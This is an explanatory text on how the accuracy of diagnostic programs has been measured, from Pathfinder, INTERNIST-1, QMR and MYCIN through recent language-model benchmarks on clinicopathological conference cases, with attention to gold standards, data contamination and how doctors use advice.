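In the earlier example, the patient has a 0.9 chance of mononucleosis and a 0.1 chance of Hodgkin's disease. Missing Hodgkin's disease is a loss of 700,000 micromorts, and treating it needlessly is a loss of 50,000. The best diagnosis for now is Hodgkin's disease, with an expected loss of 45,000. Suppose the pathologist could look for a finding that occurs in 80 percent of patients with Hodgkin's disease and 10 percent of those with mononucleosis. Hodgkin's disease remains the best diagnosis if the finding is present, but if it is absent, the chance of Hodgkin's disease drops to 2.4 percent and mononucleosis becomes the better diagnosis.

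Two errors are still possible. The patient may have Hodgkin's disease without the finding, which adds 0.1 × 0.2 × 700,000 = 14,000 micromorts to the expected loss. Or the patient may have mononucleosis with the finding, which adds 0.9 × 0.1 × 50,000 = 4,500. The observation lowers the expected loss from 45,000 to 18,500 micromorts, so it is worth 26,500. At Nathwani's later rate of $20 per micromort, a $100 test costs the equivalent of 5 micromorts.

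An observation has no value if none of its possible results would change the diagnosis. For example, a finding that occurs in 12 percent of patients with Hodgkin's disease and 10 percent of those with mononucleosis would shift the probabilities slightly, but Hodgkin's disease would remain the best diagnosis whether or not the finding was present.

The program could also display a graph to justify its advice. In the consultation that ended in a diagnosis of early AIDS, the graph showed how each possible report on monocytoid cells would change the relative likelihood of the two leading diseases, benign overgrowth and AIDS. Benign overgrowth would become slightly more likely relative to AIDS if the cells were absent, and much less likely if they were present or prominent.

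The team did not let Pathfinder state a diagnosis, because the best diagnosis varies with the patient's preferences. For the patient who dreads chemotherapy twice as much, the best initial diagnosis is mononucleosis, but looking for the finding is still worthwhile, with a value of 47,000 micromorts. Heckerman and colleagues suggest that advice about which observations to make varies less with preferences because it also depends on how informative each finding is and how much it costs to obtain. Their evidence for this was an informal study.

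Pathfinder's developers also hoped to change how doctors communicate. A pathologist normally tells the treating physician that the patient has a particular disease. With the program, the pathologist could report probabilities instead, and eventually the patient and all the doctors involved might use one shared model to choose a treatment.

### The test on 53 cases

Heckerman and Nathwani compared the two versions on cases that community pathologists had referred to Nathwani. They selected over 100 in sequence, including badly stained and badly cut slides, but had time to test only the first 53. Doyen Nguyen, a community pathologist, entered what she saw into both versions. She could follow either version's suggestions and consult a library of more than 4,000 images if she was unsure what she was seeing. She had recently trained under Nathwani and knew most of the program's terms, so she was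 better prepared than a typical user.

As in 1988, the gold standard was the probabilities Nathwani himself assigned from her list of findings, and he rated the two versions' answers without knowing which was which. The table gives standard deviations in brackets.

| | Pathfinder 1 | Pathfinder 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert rating, 0 to 10 | 7.99 (2.32) | 8.94 (1.51) |
| Agreement with the best diagnosis | 47 of 53 | 50 of 53 |
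| Average loss, in micromorts | 340 (1,684) | 16 (104) |

The ratings clearly favored Pathfinder 2, at a significance level of 0.007. The evidence that patients would be better off with it is weaker. The difference in loss had a significance level of 0.08 (0.07 in the 1989 report), and the two versions differed by only three cases in how often they agreed with the best diagnosis. The standard deviation of Pathfinder 1's loss was about five times the average, roughly what would result if two patients accounted for all of the loss.

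Heckerman and Nathwani nevertheless used the averages to judge whether the extra work was worthwhile. At $20 per micromort, they valued the improvement at about $6,000 per patient. The second version had taken about 40 more hours to build, so if the two of them together earned $400 an hour, the extra work would pay for itself after three cases. The estimate assumes that pathologists always accept the program's diagnosis, and a different result in one or two cases could change it greatly.

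### Where the improvement came from

The two versions' ratings differed by more than 1.5 points in 15 cases, and Heckerman and Nathwani looked for the reasons in each. Pathfinder 2 did better in 12 of these cases, some of which had more than one cause:

| Cause of the improvement | Cases |
|---|---|
| Nathwani gave better probabilities because he could take other findings into account | 5 |
| Partitions improved the probabilities | 4 |
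| The pathologist had observed findings that depended on one another | 3 |
| Nathwani had learned more since Pathfinder 1 | 2 |
| The probabilities were better for unknown reasons | 2 |
| The team had divided a disease into subtypes | 1 |

The network was originally meant to stop the program from counting evidence twice, but that accounts for only three cases. Most of the causes are improvements in Nathwani's probability estimates. For Pathfinder 1, he had to estimate how often the cytoplasm of the large lymphoid cells has a given color in each disease. The color depends on which type of large cell is present, so he had to average over the types in his head. For Pathfinder 2, he gave the probability of each type and then the probability of each color for that type, and the program did the averaging.

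The two cases of new learning involved clusters of epithelioid histiocytes, cells that Nathwani had wrongly said never occur in most of the diseases. He watched for them in his daily work for a year and then gave better probabilities, which would have improved a simple Bayes program too. The experiment therefore compares two knowledge bases from different years, and only part of the difference comes from the belief network.

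Combining two diseases into one can create a dependency between findings. Necrotizing lymphadenitis, a lymph node inflammation, has two types, Kikuchi and non-Kikuchi. The non-Kikuchi type always shows dead tissue and sometimes many plasma cells. The Kikuchi type may lack dead tissue but never has many plasma cells. Many plasma cells without dead tissue therefore rule out both types. If a program treats the two types as one disease, each finding is possible on its own, so simple Bayes wrongly keeps the disease on the list.

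Pathfinder 1 did better in three cases. In one, the cause was an inconsistency in the new knowledge base. When Nathwani considered a situation impossible, he gave it a probability of zero and did not have to say what the cells would look like in it. If he later changed the zero to a small number, he had to remember to fill in the missing probabilities. Heckerman and Nathwani made several such errors despite checking for them. They traced the other two cases to particular probabilities but could not explain why those had become worse.

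### Whether Pathfinder 2 matched its expert

Heckerman and Nathwani concluded from Pathfinder 2's average loss of 16 micromorts that there was "strong evidence" it was at least as accurate as Nathwani. Nathwani's loss was zero in every case because his probabilities were the gold standard. A permutation test found no significant difference between his losses and Pathfinder 2's, at a level of 0.125.

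The experiment does not support such a strong claim. Finding no significant difference in 53 cases does not show that two diagnosticians are equal. Heckerman and Nathwani reasoned that the comparison was, if anything, unfair to the program, because it could not reveal a case in which Pathfinder 2 was right and Nathwani was wrong. But it also could not reveal errors they shared. Nathwani had supplied the program's probabilities, so if he was mistaken about a disease, the program would repeat his mistake and still receive full marks.

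The result shows that Pathfinder 2 could draw nearly the same conclusions as its expert from another pathologist's observations, but not how often those conclusions were correct.

### Errors at the microscope

Pathologists' errors in reading slides limited how much a better network could improve diagnosis. When a misread finding points to the wrong disease, both versions of Pathfinder tend to favor that disease. The errors therefore hid the difference between the two versions when the true disease was the gold standard.

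Some misreadings arise because people define the same word differently. One expert called Sternberg-Reed cells, the large cells typical of Hodgkin's disease, "rare" if there were one to five in a four-square-centimeter section, while another used the word for one to ten. Four experts met to agree on exact definitions, and Nathwani decided when they could not agree. The image library in Intellipath, the commercial version of Pathfinder, was meant to help users recognize the findings.

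A federal grant abstract on Grantome describes plans for a randomized trial that would examine recognizing findings and combining them as separate problems. *Evaluation of an Expert-System on Lymph-Node Pathology* (Nathwani and colleagues, 1997) reports the results. Nineteen pathologists diagnosed 30 slides for which two experts had agreed on the correct answers. Ten used Pathfinder only for the first 15 slides, and the other nine used it only for the last 15.

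| | First 15 slides | Second 15 slides |
|---|---|---|
| With Pathfinder | 35% correct | 44% correct |
| Without Pathfinder | 27% correct | 37% correct |

Overall, the pathologists were right 40 percent of the time with the program and 32 percent without it, a significant difference (P = 0.02). On the same slides, the program added seven or eight percentage points. The group that started without Pathfinder improved by more than that, from 27 to 44 percent, but not all of the gain was due to the program. Scores were higher on the second set of slides with or without it, perhaps because the slides were easier or the pathologists had practiced.

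Pathfinder was significantly better than the pathologists at reaching a logical diagnosis from a given set of findings. After using it, the pathologists less often reported combinations of findings that fit no specific disease, though they were still wrong on most slides. In the 53-case test, Pathfinder 2 had agreed with the gold standard 94 percent of the time, but that gold standard was an expert's interpretation of the same list of findings. In this study, the pathologists also had to read the slides correctly.

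Some current programs analyze slides directly, without needing a pathologist to describe the tissue. *Evaluating the Performance of LYDIA* (2026) describes a commercial system that examines scanned lymph nodes and marks areas containing tumor on a heat map. Detecting tumors is a narrower task than choosing among 60 diseases. Concerns about trust and about AI displacing pathologists still limit the use of such tools.

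### A rival program without probabilities

A 1995 comparison was less favorable to Intellipath, Pathfinder's commercial version. Three pathologists used Intellipath and Professor Amadeus, a program that matched cases against defined diagnostic patterns without using probabilities, on 57 lymph-node biopsies. Intellipath was right in 63.2 to 71.9 percent of cases, depending on the pathologist's experience, and Professor Amadeus in 93 to 96.5 percent.

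The comparison was probably not independent. Professor Amadeus was most likely the work of the people who ran it, since they had published a "multiparameter" program for lymph-node diagnosis the year before and credited Professor Amadeus's success partly to its "multiparameter approach". Two of them had also helped with the 53-case test of Pathfinder.

They used Intellipath's Kiel edition, apparently named after a European classification of lymphomas. Intellipath had gone on sale in 1988, and Heckerman and colleagues wrote in 1992 that they had only recently added the latest Pathfinder to it. The Kiel edition may therefore have used either simple Bayes or a belief network.

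The other reasons given for the difference were that Professor Amadeus had fewer errors in its knowledge base and handled the pathologists' input better. Neither reason counts against using probability, but the gap of more than 20 percentage points is far larger than any difference between the two versions of Pathfinder. This suggests that a sound formula cannot make up for errors in the knowledge base or in how users enter their findings.

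### QMR-DT: several diseases at once

Pathfinder could assume that a patient had one disease. In general internal medicine, patients often have several, so the researchers who rebuilt QMR with probabilities needed a different network. Their program, QMR-DT (DT for "decision-theoretic"), took its links between diseases and findings from the INTERNIST-1 disease profiles. *Problem Formulation as the Reduction of a Decision Model* (1990) gives the network's size as 534 diseases, 4,040 findings and 40,740 arrows from diseases to findings.

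QMR-DT's prior probabilities came from about 192,000 patients discharged from American hospitals in 1984, according to Shwe and Cooper's *An Empirical Analysis of Likelihood-Weighting Simulation on a Large, Multiply-Connected Belief Network* (1990). The program left out INTERNIST-1's links between diseases and treated each disease as independent of the others until the doctor entered findings.

Some findings have as many as 150 possible causes. A full table for such a finding would need a probability for every combination of 150 diseases. QMR-DT avoided this with a rule called the noisy-OR, which assumes that each disease acts separately and that the finding is absent only if every disease present fails to produce it:

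P(finding present) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

where each p is the probability that one of the patient's diseases would produce the finding by itself. If two diseases produce a fever with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, a patient with both has a fever with a probability of 1 − 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.9. The rule needs 150 numbers for 150 causes.

The noisy-OR can also handle the reasoning in the appendicitis and ectopic pregnancy example, which MYCIN's rules could not. Suppose two diseases each have a prior probability of 1 percent, each produces a finding 90 percent of the time, and nothing else causes it. If the finding is present, each disease has a probability of about 50 percent. If a test then confirms one of them, the probability of the other falls to about 1 percent, because the confirmed disease already explains the finding.

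Because of this flexibility, exact calculation takes a great deal of computation. The 534 diseases can be present or absent in 2⁵³⁴ combinations, a number with 161 digits. The program can handle absent findings easily because every disease must have failed to produce them, so it can account for each disease separately. A present finding means that at least one disease produced it but doesn't show which, so the program has to consider the diseases together.

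Heckerman's *A Tractable Inference Algorithm for Diagnosing Multiple Diseases* (1989) introduced a method called Quickscore, which replaces present findings with absent ones. The probability that two findings are both present is:

1 − P(first absent) − P(second absent) + P(both absent)

Each term is easy to calculate, but every additional positive finding doubles the number of terms. Ten positive findings require 1,024 terms, and 35 require about 34 billion. *Recognition Networks for Approximate Inference in BN20 Networks* (2001) estimates that a single disease would produce roughly 35 positive findings if a doctor recorded everything. *Multiplicative Factorization of Noisy-Max* (1999) reports cases with up to 50, and reports stopping some calculations when they passed two million multiplications.

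Researchers turned to approximations. Shwe and Cooper used simulation, in which the program draws random combinations of diseases and gives more weight to those that explain the findings well. *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network* (Jaakkola and Jordan, 1999) replaced the difficult expressions for some present findings with simpler ones that let the program treat the diseases separately again. Cases with many present findings need such methods most, but they are also where the methods are hardest to check, because there is no exact answer to compare with.

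The difficulty remained after QMR-DT. *Variational hybridization and transformation for large inaccurate noisy-or networks* (2016) describes a network of the same design for a medical messaging service. Its builders planned to extend the network to about 40,000 conditions, and they too relied on approximation to answer patients in real time.

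## Testing a program's accuracy against doctors

A program can combine its numbers correctly and still misdiagnose a patient if its medical knowledge is wrong or omits the patient's disease. The Pathfinder experiments were poorly suited to detecting such errors, because the same expert supplied both the program's knowledge and the gold standard. To compare a program with doctors in general, researchers have to choose cases, define a correct answer, and decide who enters the findings and who judges the answers. These choices can greatly affect the results. QMR, the successor to INTERNIST-1, succeeded in 93 percent of cases in one test and about 40 percent in another.

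### Published teaching cases

Many of the test cases come from the clinicopathological conferences (CPCs) of Massachusetts General Hospital, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* has published since 1923. At each conference, an expert who usually did not treat the patient receives a summary of the case and works out a diagnosis. The hospital then reveals the results of further tests and the final diagnosis. A CPC therefore gives researchers a hard case, a well-established diagnosis and an expert's attempt to reach it.

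Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Medical Artificial Intelligence Using a Century of Cases*, trace the idea of solving clinicopathological conferences (CPCs) by computer to the late 1950s and warn that careless use of these cases can exaggerate how well a program would diagnose real patients. The hospital chooses the cases for teaching, and the summaries are full of relevant facts. A doctor seeing a new patient usually faces a more common disease and has to work out which facts are relevant.

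### The 1982 test of INTERNIST-1

The Pittsburgh group had run hundreds of cases, including many CPCs, through INTERNIST-1 to improve it. Testing the program on those cases again would have overstated its accuracy. The group instead tested it on cases from 1969, a year they had never used, and left the knowledge base unchanged throughout the test.

They reviewed 42 consecutive cases and rejected any with a major diagnosis, meaning one central to the patient's problem, that was missing from the knowledge base. This left 19 cases with 43 major diagnoses. The program received only findings that had also been given to the conference's expert, called the discussant.

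Miller and colleagues compared the program with the discussants and with the hospital clinicians who had treated the patients. They called a diagnosis definitive if the program or a doctor stated it outright, and tentative if it came first on an unresolved list. A correct diagnosis lower on the list counted as a miss.

| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital clinicians | Discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, definitive | 17 | 23 | 29 |
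| Correct, tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| All correct, out of 43 | 25 (58%) | 28 (65%) | 35 (81%) |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| False, definitive | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| False, tentative | 6 | 5 | 2 |

INTERNIST-1 missed more diagnoses than either group of doctors, but it named slightly fewer diseases that the patients did not have (11, against 13 for each group). Its definitive diagnoses were correct 17 times out of 22, or 77 percent, compared with 74 percent for the clinicians and 73 percent for the discussants. The program required a 90-point lead over competing diseases to make a definitive diagnosis, which may explain why it made fewer of them than the doctors did.

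Of the 18 diagnoses that the program missed, the clinicians, the discussant or both also missed 11. In seven other instances, the program was right when the clinicians or the discussant had failed. The discussants were also wrong in four of the five situations where the program made a false definitive diagnosis.

The group traced some errors to missing or incorrect entries in the knowledge base and others to the program's design. The most common error, which occurred six times, was attributing a finding to the wrong disease.

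Miller and colleagues thought the program had done remarkably well for such simple methods, but concluded that it "does not yet possess sufficient reliability for clinical application". They added that nobody should use CPCs to validate a program for clinical use. Once they had improved the program, the next step would be a trial on new patients to measure its accuracy, cost and danger.

The way the group prepared the cases could also have biased the test. Before anyone entered the findings, project members read the final diagnoses to decide which cases qualified. Someone who knows the answer can unintentionally favor it when choosing which details of a long case to enter and how to word them.

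### Diseases missing from the knowledge base

Rejecting 23 of the 42 cases made sense for studying how the program reasoned, because it could never reach a diagnosis that was not in its knowledge base. But its 58 percent accuracy applies only to patients whose diseases are in the knowledge base, and a doctor with a puzzling patient does not know in advance whether that is true.

As a rough calculation, suppose the knowledge base covered 72 percent of major diagnoses, which is within the group's own estimate. If the program found 58 percent of those and none of the others, it would find about 42 percent of all major diagnoses (0.72 × 0.58). The hospital clinicians' lead would grow from 7 percentage points to about 23 if they did as well on the rejected cases as on the accepted ones.

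This calculation is only an illustration, since the group did not run the program on the rejected cases. It assumes that the covered diagnoses in those cases would have been as easy to find as the ones in the test. That is plausible, because Miller and colleagues reported that the excluded diagnoses were neither rarer nor more complex than the others. (The 42 percent figure in their paper is the share of cases they expected to qualify if each had three major diagnoses.) The calculation also leaves out false diagnoses the program might make from the findings of a disease missing from its knowledge base.

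*Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, 1994) tested the commercial programs DXplain, Iliad, QMR and Meditel. Ten expert clinicians wrote summaries of 105 difficult cases from real patients. The programs listed the correct diagnosis in 52 to 71 percent of cases, and none was best on every measure.

Berner, Jackson and Algina (1996) used the same cases in *Relationships Among Performance Scores of Four Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* and found that all four programs were significantly more likely to list the correct diagnosis if it was in their knowledge base. The number of diagnoses a program listed did not significantly affect this likelihood, so a builder could not make up for missing diseases by having the program suggest more of the ones it knew.

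### Complete and incomplete cases

Researchers at a hospital in Calgary tested QMR on more ordinary patients. They screened 1,144 consecutive admissions to a medical teaching unit and found 154 patients who had arrived with an undiagnosed illness and later received a proven diagnosis. Two physicians who did not know the final diagnoses entered the findings separately. The correct disease was among QMR's top five suggestions in 40 percent of cases for one physician and 36 percent for the other, a difference that chance could easily explain.

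QMR's knowledge base lacked the correct diagnosis in 17 of the 154 cases. Excluding those cases raised the success rates only to 45 and 41 percent, so missing diseases explained few of the failures.

The amount of information probably mattered more. In an earlier test on 27 CPCs, QMR had listed the correct disease among its top five in 93 percent of cases. Users in that test had entered everything eventually known about each patient, including the results of investigations. The Calgary physicians entered only what a consultant would know when first asked to see the patient. The two sets of cases also differed in other ways, so information may not explain the whole gap. The Calgary test was still closer to how a doctor would use the program, because a doctor needs little help once investigations have made the diagnosis clear.

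The score also depends on how far down the list a correct answer still counts. In Calgary, the correct disease ranked first in 23 percent of cases and appeared somewhere on the list in 65 percent. For one woman with an abscess near an ovary, QMR ranked the correct diagnosis 156th among more than 200 suggestions, which would have counted as a success if the test had accepted any position.

Berner and colleagues therefore also asked how useful the rest of the list was. Their experts considered only 19 to 37 percent of a program's suggestions relevant, depending on the program. On average, each program left out more than half the diagnoses that the experts thought reasonable. It also suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of but accepted as relevant. A doctor able to recognize those two could benefit from the list, while a less experienced one might pursue the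 irrelevant suggestions. In an accompanying editorial, *A Report Card on Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, Kassirer (1994) gave the programs a C.

### Judging MYCIN's advice without knowing its source

MYCIN recommended treatment as well as identifying likely infections, so its builders could not simply check its advice against the bacterium that the laboratory eventually found. *The Problem of Evaluation* explains that MYCIN might sensibly recommend drugs for four likely bacteria when the patient had a fifth that no expert would have expected. The patient's recovery was not a reliable measure either, since some patients die despite the best treatment and others recover despite poor treatment. The builders decided to count MYCIN's advice as correct if experts agreed with it.

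In the first study, five Stanford specialists reviewed MYCIN's advice on 15 patients with blood infections. The second study also used 15 patients, with five judges from Stanford and five from other centers. The approval rate was about 75 percent in both studies. This disappointed the team, who had wanted a majority of experts to approve the advice in at least 90 percent of cases before anyone used the program on patients.

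The judges in both studies knew that the advice came from a computer, and some of their comments suggested that this had affected their ratings. One judge objected that a computer could not appreciate how sick a patient was. Neither study showed what approval rate a human specialist would have received.

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) dealt with both problems. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases of meningitis, including at least one each of bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous infection. For each case, the researchers collected ten prescriptions. One came from MYCIN, one was the treatment the patient had received, and the others came from seven Stanford physicians and a medical student. The physicians and the student could use textbooks and take as long as they liked.

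Eight meningitis specialists from outside Stanford then rated all 100 prescriptions. The researchers put the prescriptions in the same format and in random order, and did not tell the specialists that a computer had written some of them.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases where most judges approved | Cases where the drugs did not cover a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
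| Specialist in training | 60% | 5 of 10 | 1 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 57.5% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists, on average | 55.5% | 4.4 of 10 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 of 10 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 of 10 | 3 |

MYCIN had the highest approval rate in the new study, at 65 percent. This was lower than the 75 percent that had disappointed its builders earlier, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the cases and judges were different. Even faculty specialists fell far short of 90 percent in the new study, which showed that this target had been unrealistic.

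The patients' own doctors also covered every treatable infection, but partly by prescribing more drugs than MYCIN did. They gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough.

Out of 80 ratings, MYCIN received only two more approvals than the highest-rated faculty member, so the result does not show that it was better than the best doctors. Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the group, later used the data to score the eight judges by how often they approved of one another's treatments. They averaged about 70 percent, and half of them scored higher than MYCIN.

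Letsinger also found that two judges agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59 percent of the time. Judges approving prescriptions at random, at the same overall rate, would have agreed about half the time. In one case of meningitis, MYCIN recommended penicillin, as did four of the judges. The other four wanted to add a second drug until the laboratory had identified the bacterium, and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable. Some judges also contradicted themselves, for example by rating identical treatments differently.

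Such disagreement makes a single expert a weak gold standard. It also makes a program's approval rate hard to interpret unless the same judges have also rated doctors on the same cases.

### Language models and the same conferences

CPCs are again a common test, now for large language models. Buckley and colleagues built a set of tests called CPC-Bench and gave several models the opening presentations of 377 cases published from 2015 to early 2025. OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60 percent of cases and in its top ten in 84 percent. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked it in the top ten in 78 percent of cases, Anthropic's Claude 4.0 Sonnet in 69 percent and Meta's Llama 3.1 in 58 percent. Newer models have since replaced all four.

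For comparison, the researchers cite 20 internal medicine physicians who could search the internet and ranked the correct diagnosis first in 24 percent of cases and in the top ten in 45 percent. These doctors had worked on an earlier set of 302 cases. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023) describes a set of the same size, chosen from 326 CPCs mainly by removing those about managing an illness. The case texts left out the final diagnosis, the expert's discussion and any later scans or biopsies. The doctors and the models worked on different cases, so the comparison is approximate, but a gap of almost 40 points is too large to attribute to that difference alone.

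The result also depends on which doctors the program is compared with. The 1982 test compared INTERNIST-1 with the discussants, who did much better than the hospital clinicians. CPC-Bench uses general internists for its accuracy comparison. Its researchers also compared discussants with Dr. CaBot, a program built on o3 that searches medical journals and writes in a discussant's style, but on the quality of the writing rather than accuracy. Five physicians read pairs of discussions, correctly identified the computer's in only 16 of 62 trials, and rated CaBot's discussions more highly. This does not show that CaBot was more accurate than the discussants, because a well-argued discussion can still reach the wrong diagnosis.

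Another language model, GPT-4.1, marked whether each answer was correct. On 1,467 lists that physicians had already marked, its marks matched theirs 86 percent of the time. The 14 percent disagreement is larger than the six-point gap between o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but much smaller than the gap between o3 and the doctors.

CPC-Bench is also more lenient than the 1982 test in that a model can list nine wrong diseases and still succeed if the tenth is right. Miller and colleagues reported false diagnoses separately because a doctor may act on them.

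### Findings that a doctor has already selected

A CPC presentation includes many findings that a doctor had to think to look for. If a case notes that the patient had no swollen lymph nodes, for example, the reader can infer that someone considered a disease that causes them. When Buckley and colleagues removed the normal findings from the cases, the models ranked the correct diagnosis first about 4 to 5 percentage points less often, so normal findings account for only a small part of the models' success.

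Giving the models less information about each case had a larger effect. The researchers divided each presentation into events, such as the patient's months at home before admission. After the first event, o3 included the correct diagnosis in its list in only 27 percent of cases. Its accuracy had risen by 29 percentage points by the fifth event. When given only the images and tables from a case, o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first 19 percent of the time.

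In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori, Daswani and colleagues (including Eric Horvitz, one of Pathfinder's builders) converted 304 CPCs into consultations that begin with two or three sentences about the patient. The program or doctor being tested then chooses which questions to ask and which tests to order, and eventually commits to one diagnosis.

A separate language model, the "gatekeeper", holds the complete case and reveals only what the user requests. If the user orders a test that the original doctors never ran, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result. At first it reported such results as unavailable, but this revealed that the doctors had not run the test. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies and flagged eight, none of which gave away the diagnosis.

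The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek. They also built MAI-DxO, which has one language model play five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of diseases, the second chooses tests, the third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth looks for cheaper tests and the fifth checks for consistency. The table shows the accuracy of the human doctors, two models working alone and two versions of MAI-DxO, and the average cost of each patient's visits and tests.

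| | Correct final diagnosis | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, limited budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The models worked on all 304 cases, while the doctors worked on only the 56 most recent. The models tended to do better on those 56 than on the full set, so the difference in cases does not explain their lead over the doctors.

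OpenAI's o3 ordered far more tests than the doctors did, but MAI-DxO reached similar accuracy for less than a third of o3's cost. In one case, a patient in the hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Working alone, o3 identified an antibiotic as a possible cause, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO used a question about whether the patient had swallowed any hand sanitizer and a blood test to confirm the answer, for a total of $795. Pathfinder had similarly chosen its observations by weighing what each could reveal against its cost.

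The 21 doctors were 17 primary care physicians and four hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. The best of them solved 41 percent of the cases. Nori and colleagues did not allow them to use search engines, because they might have found the published cases. In normal practice, the doctors could have looked things up, asked colleagues or sent the patient to a specialist. The models therefore outperformed generalists working alone on unusually difficult cases, but the study did not compare them with a hospital's specialists working together.

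Every patient in this test also had a disease considered worth publishing, so, as Nori and colleagues point out, they could not measure how often a program would diagnose a serious disease in a healthy person. A program that orders many tests and favors rare diagnoses might do well on CPCs but cause needless alarm in a general clinic.

### Whether a model has seen the cases before

Language models learn from large collections of text, which may include the test cases and their answers. The Pittsburgh group could avoid this by choosing test cases from a year they had never used. Outside researchers often cannot check what a company used to train its model. Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that some of their cases may have been in the training data.

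Nori and colleagues kept the 56 most recent cases hidden from their own team until they had finished designing MAI-DxO. Most of these cases appeared after the models' training data ended, so accuracy should have fallen on them if the models had mainly been recalling published answers. MAI-DxO did about as well on them as on the 248 older cases, and it kept its advantage over the models working alone. The test does not rule out recall in individual cases, but it makes it an unlikely explanation for the overall result.

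Unpublished cases are a stronger safeguard. *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025) used 36 of them to compare DXplain, which dates from 1984, with now-outdated versions of ChatGPT and Gemini. It counted a system as successful if the correct diagnosis was among its top 25 suggestions.

| | With laboratory results | Without laboratory results |
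|---|---|---|
| DXplain | 72% | 56% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 42% |
| Gemini | 58% | 39% |

Mass General Brigham's *Traditional Diagnostic Decision Support Systems Outperform Generative AI for Diagnosing Disease* announced these results, but the differences were not statistically significant. With laboratory results included, DXplain led ChatGPT by three patients. The systems also did well on different cases, since the language models found the correct diagnosis in six of nine cases that DXplain missed.

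The study is good evidence that a well-maintained expert system could still compete with general-purpose language models of that generation. It does not show how DXplain would compare with current models. The top-25 rule is also generous, since the Calgary researchers considered five diagnoses a practical number for a doctor to investigate.

In a 2026 revision of their paper, Buckley and colleagues tested a version of CaBot that used GPT-5.4, a newer model than o3. They gave it summary letters about 72 patients whose own doctors had been unable to diagnose them. Doctors had referred these patients to the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American research program for people with unexplained illnesses. CaBot listed possible diagnoses for each patient, and a genetic counselor checked whether the list contained the right disease or gene.

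CaBot succeeded in 46 of the 72 cases, or 64 percent, but the network had evaluated and diagnosed only 26 of the 72 patients. CaBot named the correct disease or gene for 13 of those 26. For the other 46 patients, CaBot was scored against a diagnosis that the network had suggested from the medical records without a full evaluation, and it matched 33 of them. Those 33 matches show that two readings of a patient's records agreed, but both readings could be wrong.

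The 50 percent on confirmed diagnoses is therefore the better measure of accuracy, although with 26 patients the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 70 percent. The result is still impressive, since these patients' earlier doctors had failed to find the cause. But the letters summarized extensive investigations, so CaBot started with information that those doctors had spent a long time collecting.

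### The final diagnosis and the list that precedes it

A model's accuracy on complete cases may be a poor guide to its performance earlier in an illness. In April 2026, Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reported a test of 21 models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and versions of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The researchers revealed each of 29 published cases in stages, starting with the patient's age, sex and symptoms, then adding the examination and laboratory results. The models may have encountered these cases in training. Medical students graded the answers.

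Every model named the correct final diagnosis more than 90 percent of the time once it had all the relevant information, but every model failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80 percent of the time. With a real patient, such early mistakes could lead a model to order the wrong tests, but in this evaluation a model that failed at this step still received the next set of findings.

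The second figure seems to conflict with the CPC-Bench result, in which o3 included the correct disease in its top ten in 84 percent of cases, because the two tests measure different things. CPC-Bench gives the model the whole presentation and checks whether its list includes the correct disease. The test of 21 models asked for a list early in the case and judged whether the list as a whole was appropriate. Berner and colleagues found a similar difference in 1994, when programs often listed the correct disease but left out more than half of the experts' other reasonable diagnoses.

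The failure rate of more than 80 percent is harder to interpret than the final-diagnosis score because experts often disagree about which diseases belong on an early list. The rate also measures the models against an ideal answer instead of against doctors. MYCIN's 75 percent approval disappointed its builders until they saw how doctors scored under the same conditions.

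## Testing whether doctors diagnose better with the program

A full INTERNIST-1 consultation took a doctor 60 to 90 minutes. Miller recalls that the group gave up this "Greek Oracle" model because most clinicians keep some diagnostic ability when they meet a hard case. QMR instead gave quick answers to narrower questions. For a patient with fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and anemia, it listed 135 possibilities, with a bacterial infection of the heart at the top. The doctor had to decide which ones deserved attention.

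A program that advises doctors can be accurate and still do little for patients. The doctor chooses which findings to enter, may ignore a correct suggestion, and may drop a correct diagnosis for a wrong one. Researchers therefore have to test the doctor and the program together.

### Accepting good and bad advice

Suppose a doctor working alone is right in 60 of 100 cases and a program is right in 70. Suppose also that the program does equally well on the cases the doctor gets right and the ones the doctor gets wrong. It then has the correct answer for 28 of the doctor's 40 errors, and a wrong answer for 18 of the doctor's 60 successes. The combined result is:

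correct with the program = 60 + 28 × (share of correct suggestions accepted) − 18 × (share of wrong suggestions accepted)

The same calculation works for programs of other accuracies:

| Program's accuracy | Correct suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions accepted | Doctor's score with the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | all | none | 88 |
| 70% | half | a third | 68 |
| 70% | a quarter | half | 58 |
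| 80% | a quarter | half | 62 |
| 50% | half | a tenth | 67 |

The doctor in the third row diagnoses less accurately with the program, even though the program is more accurate than the doctor. In the last row, the program is less accurate than the doctor but still helps, because the doctor is good at recognizing its mistakes.

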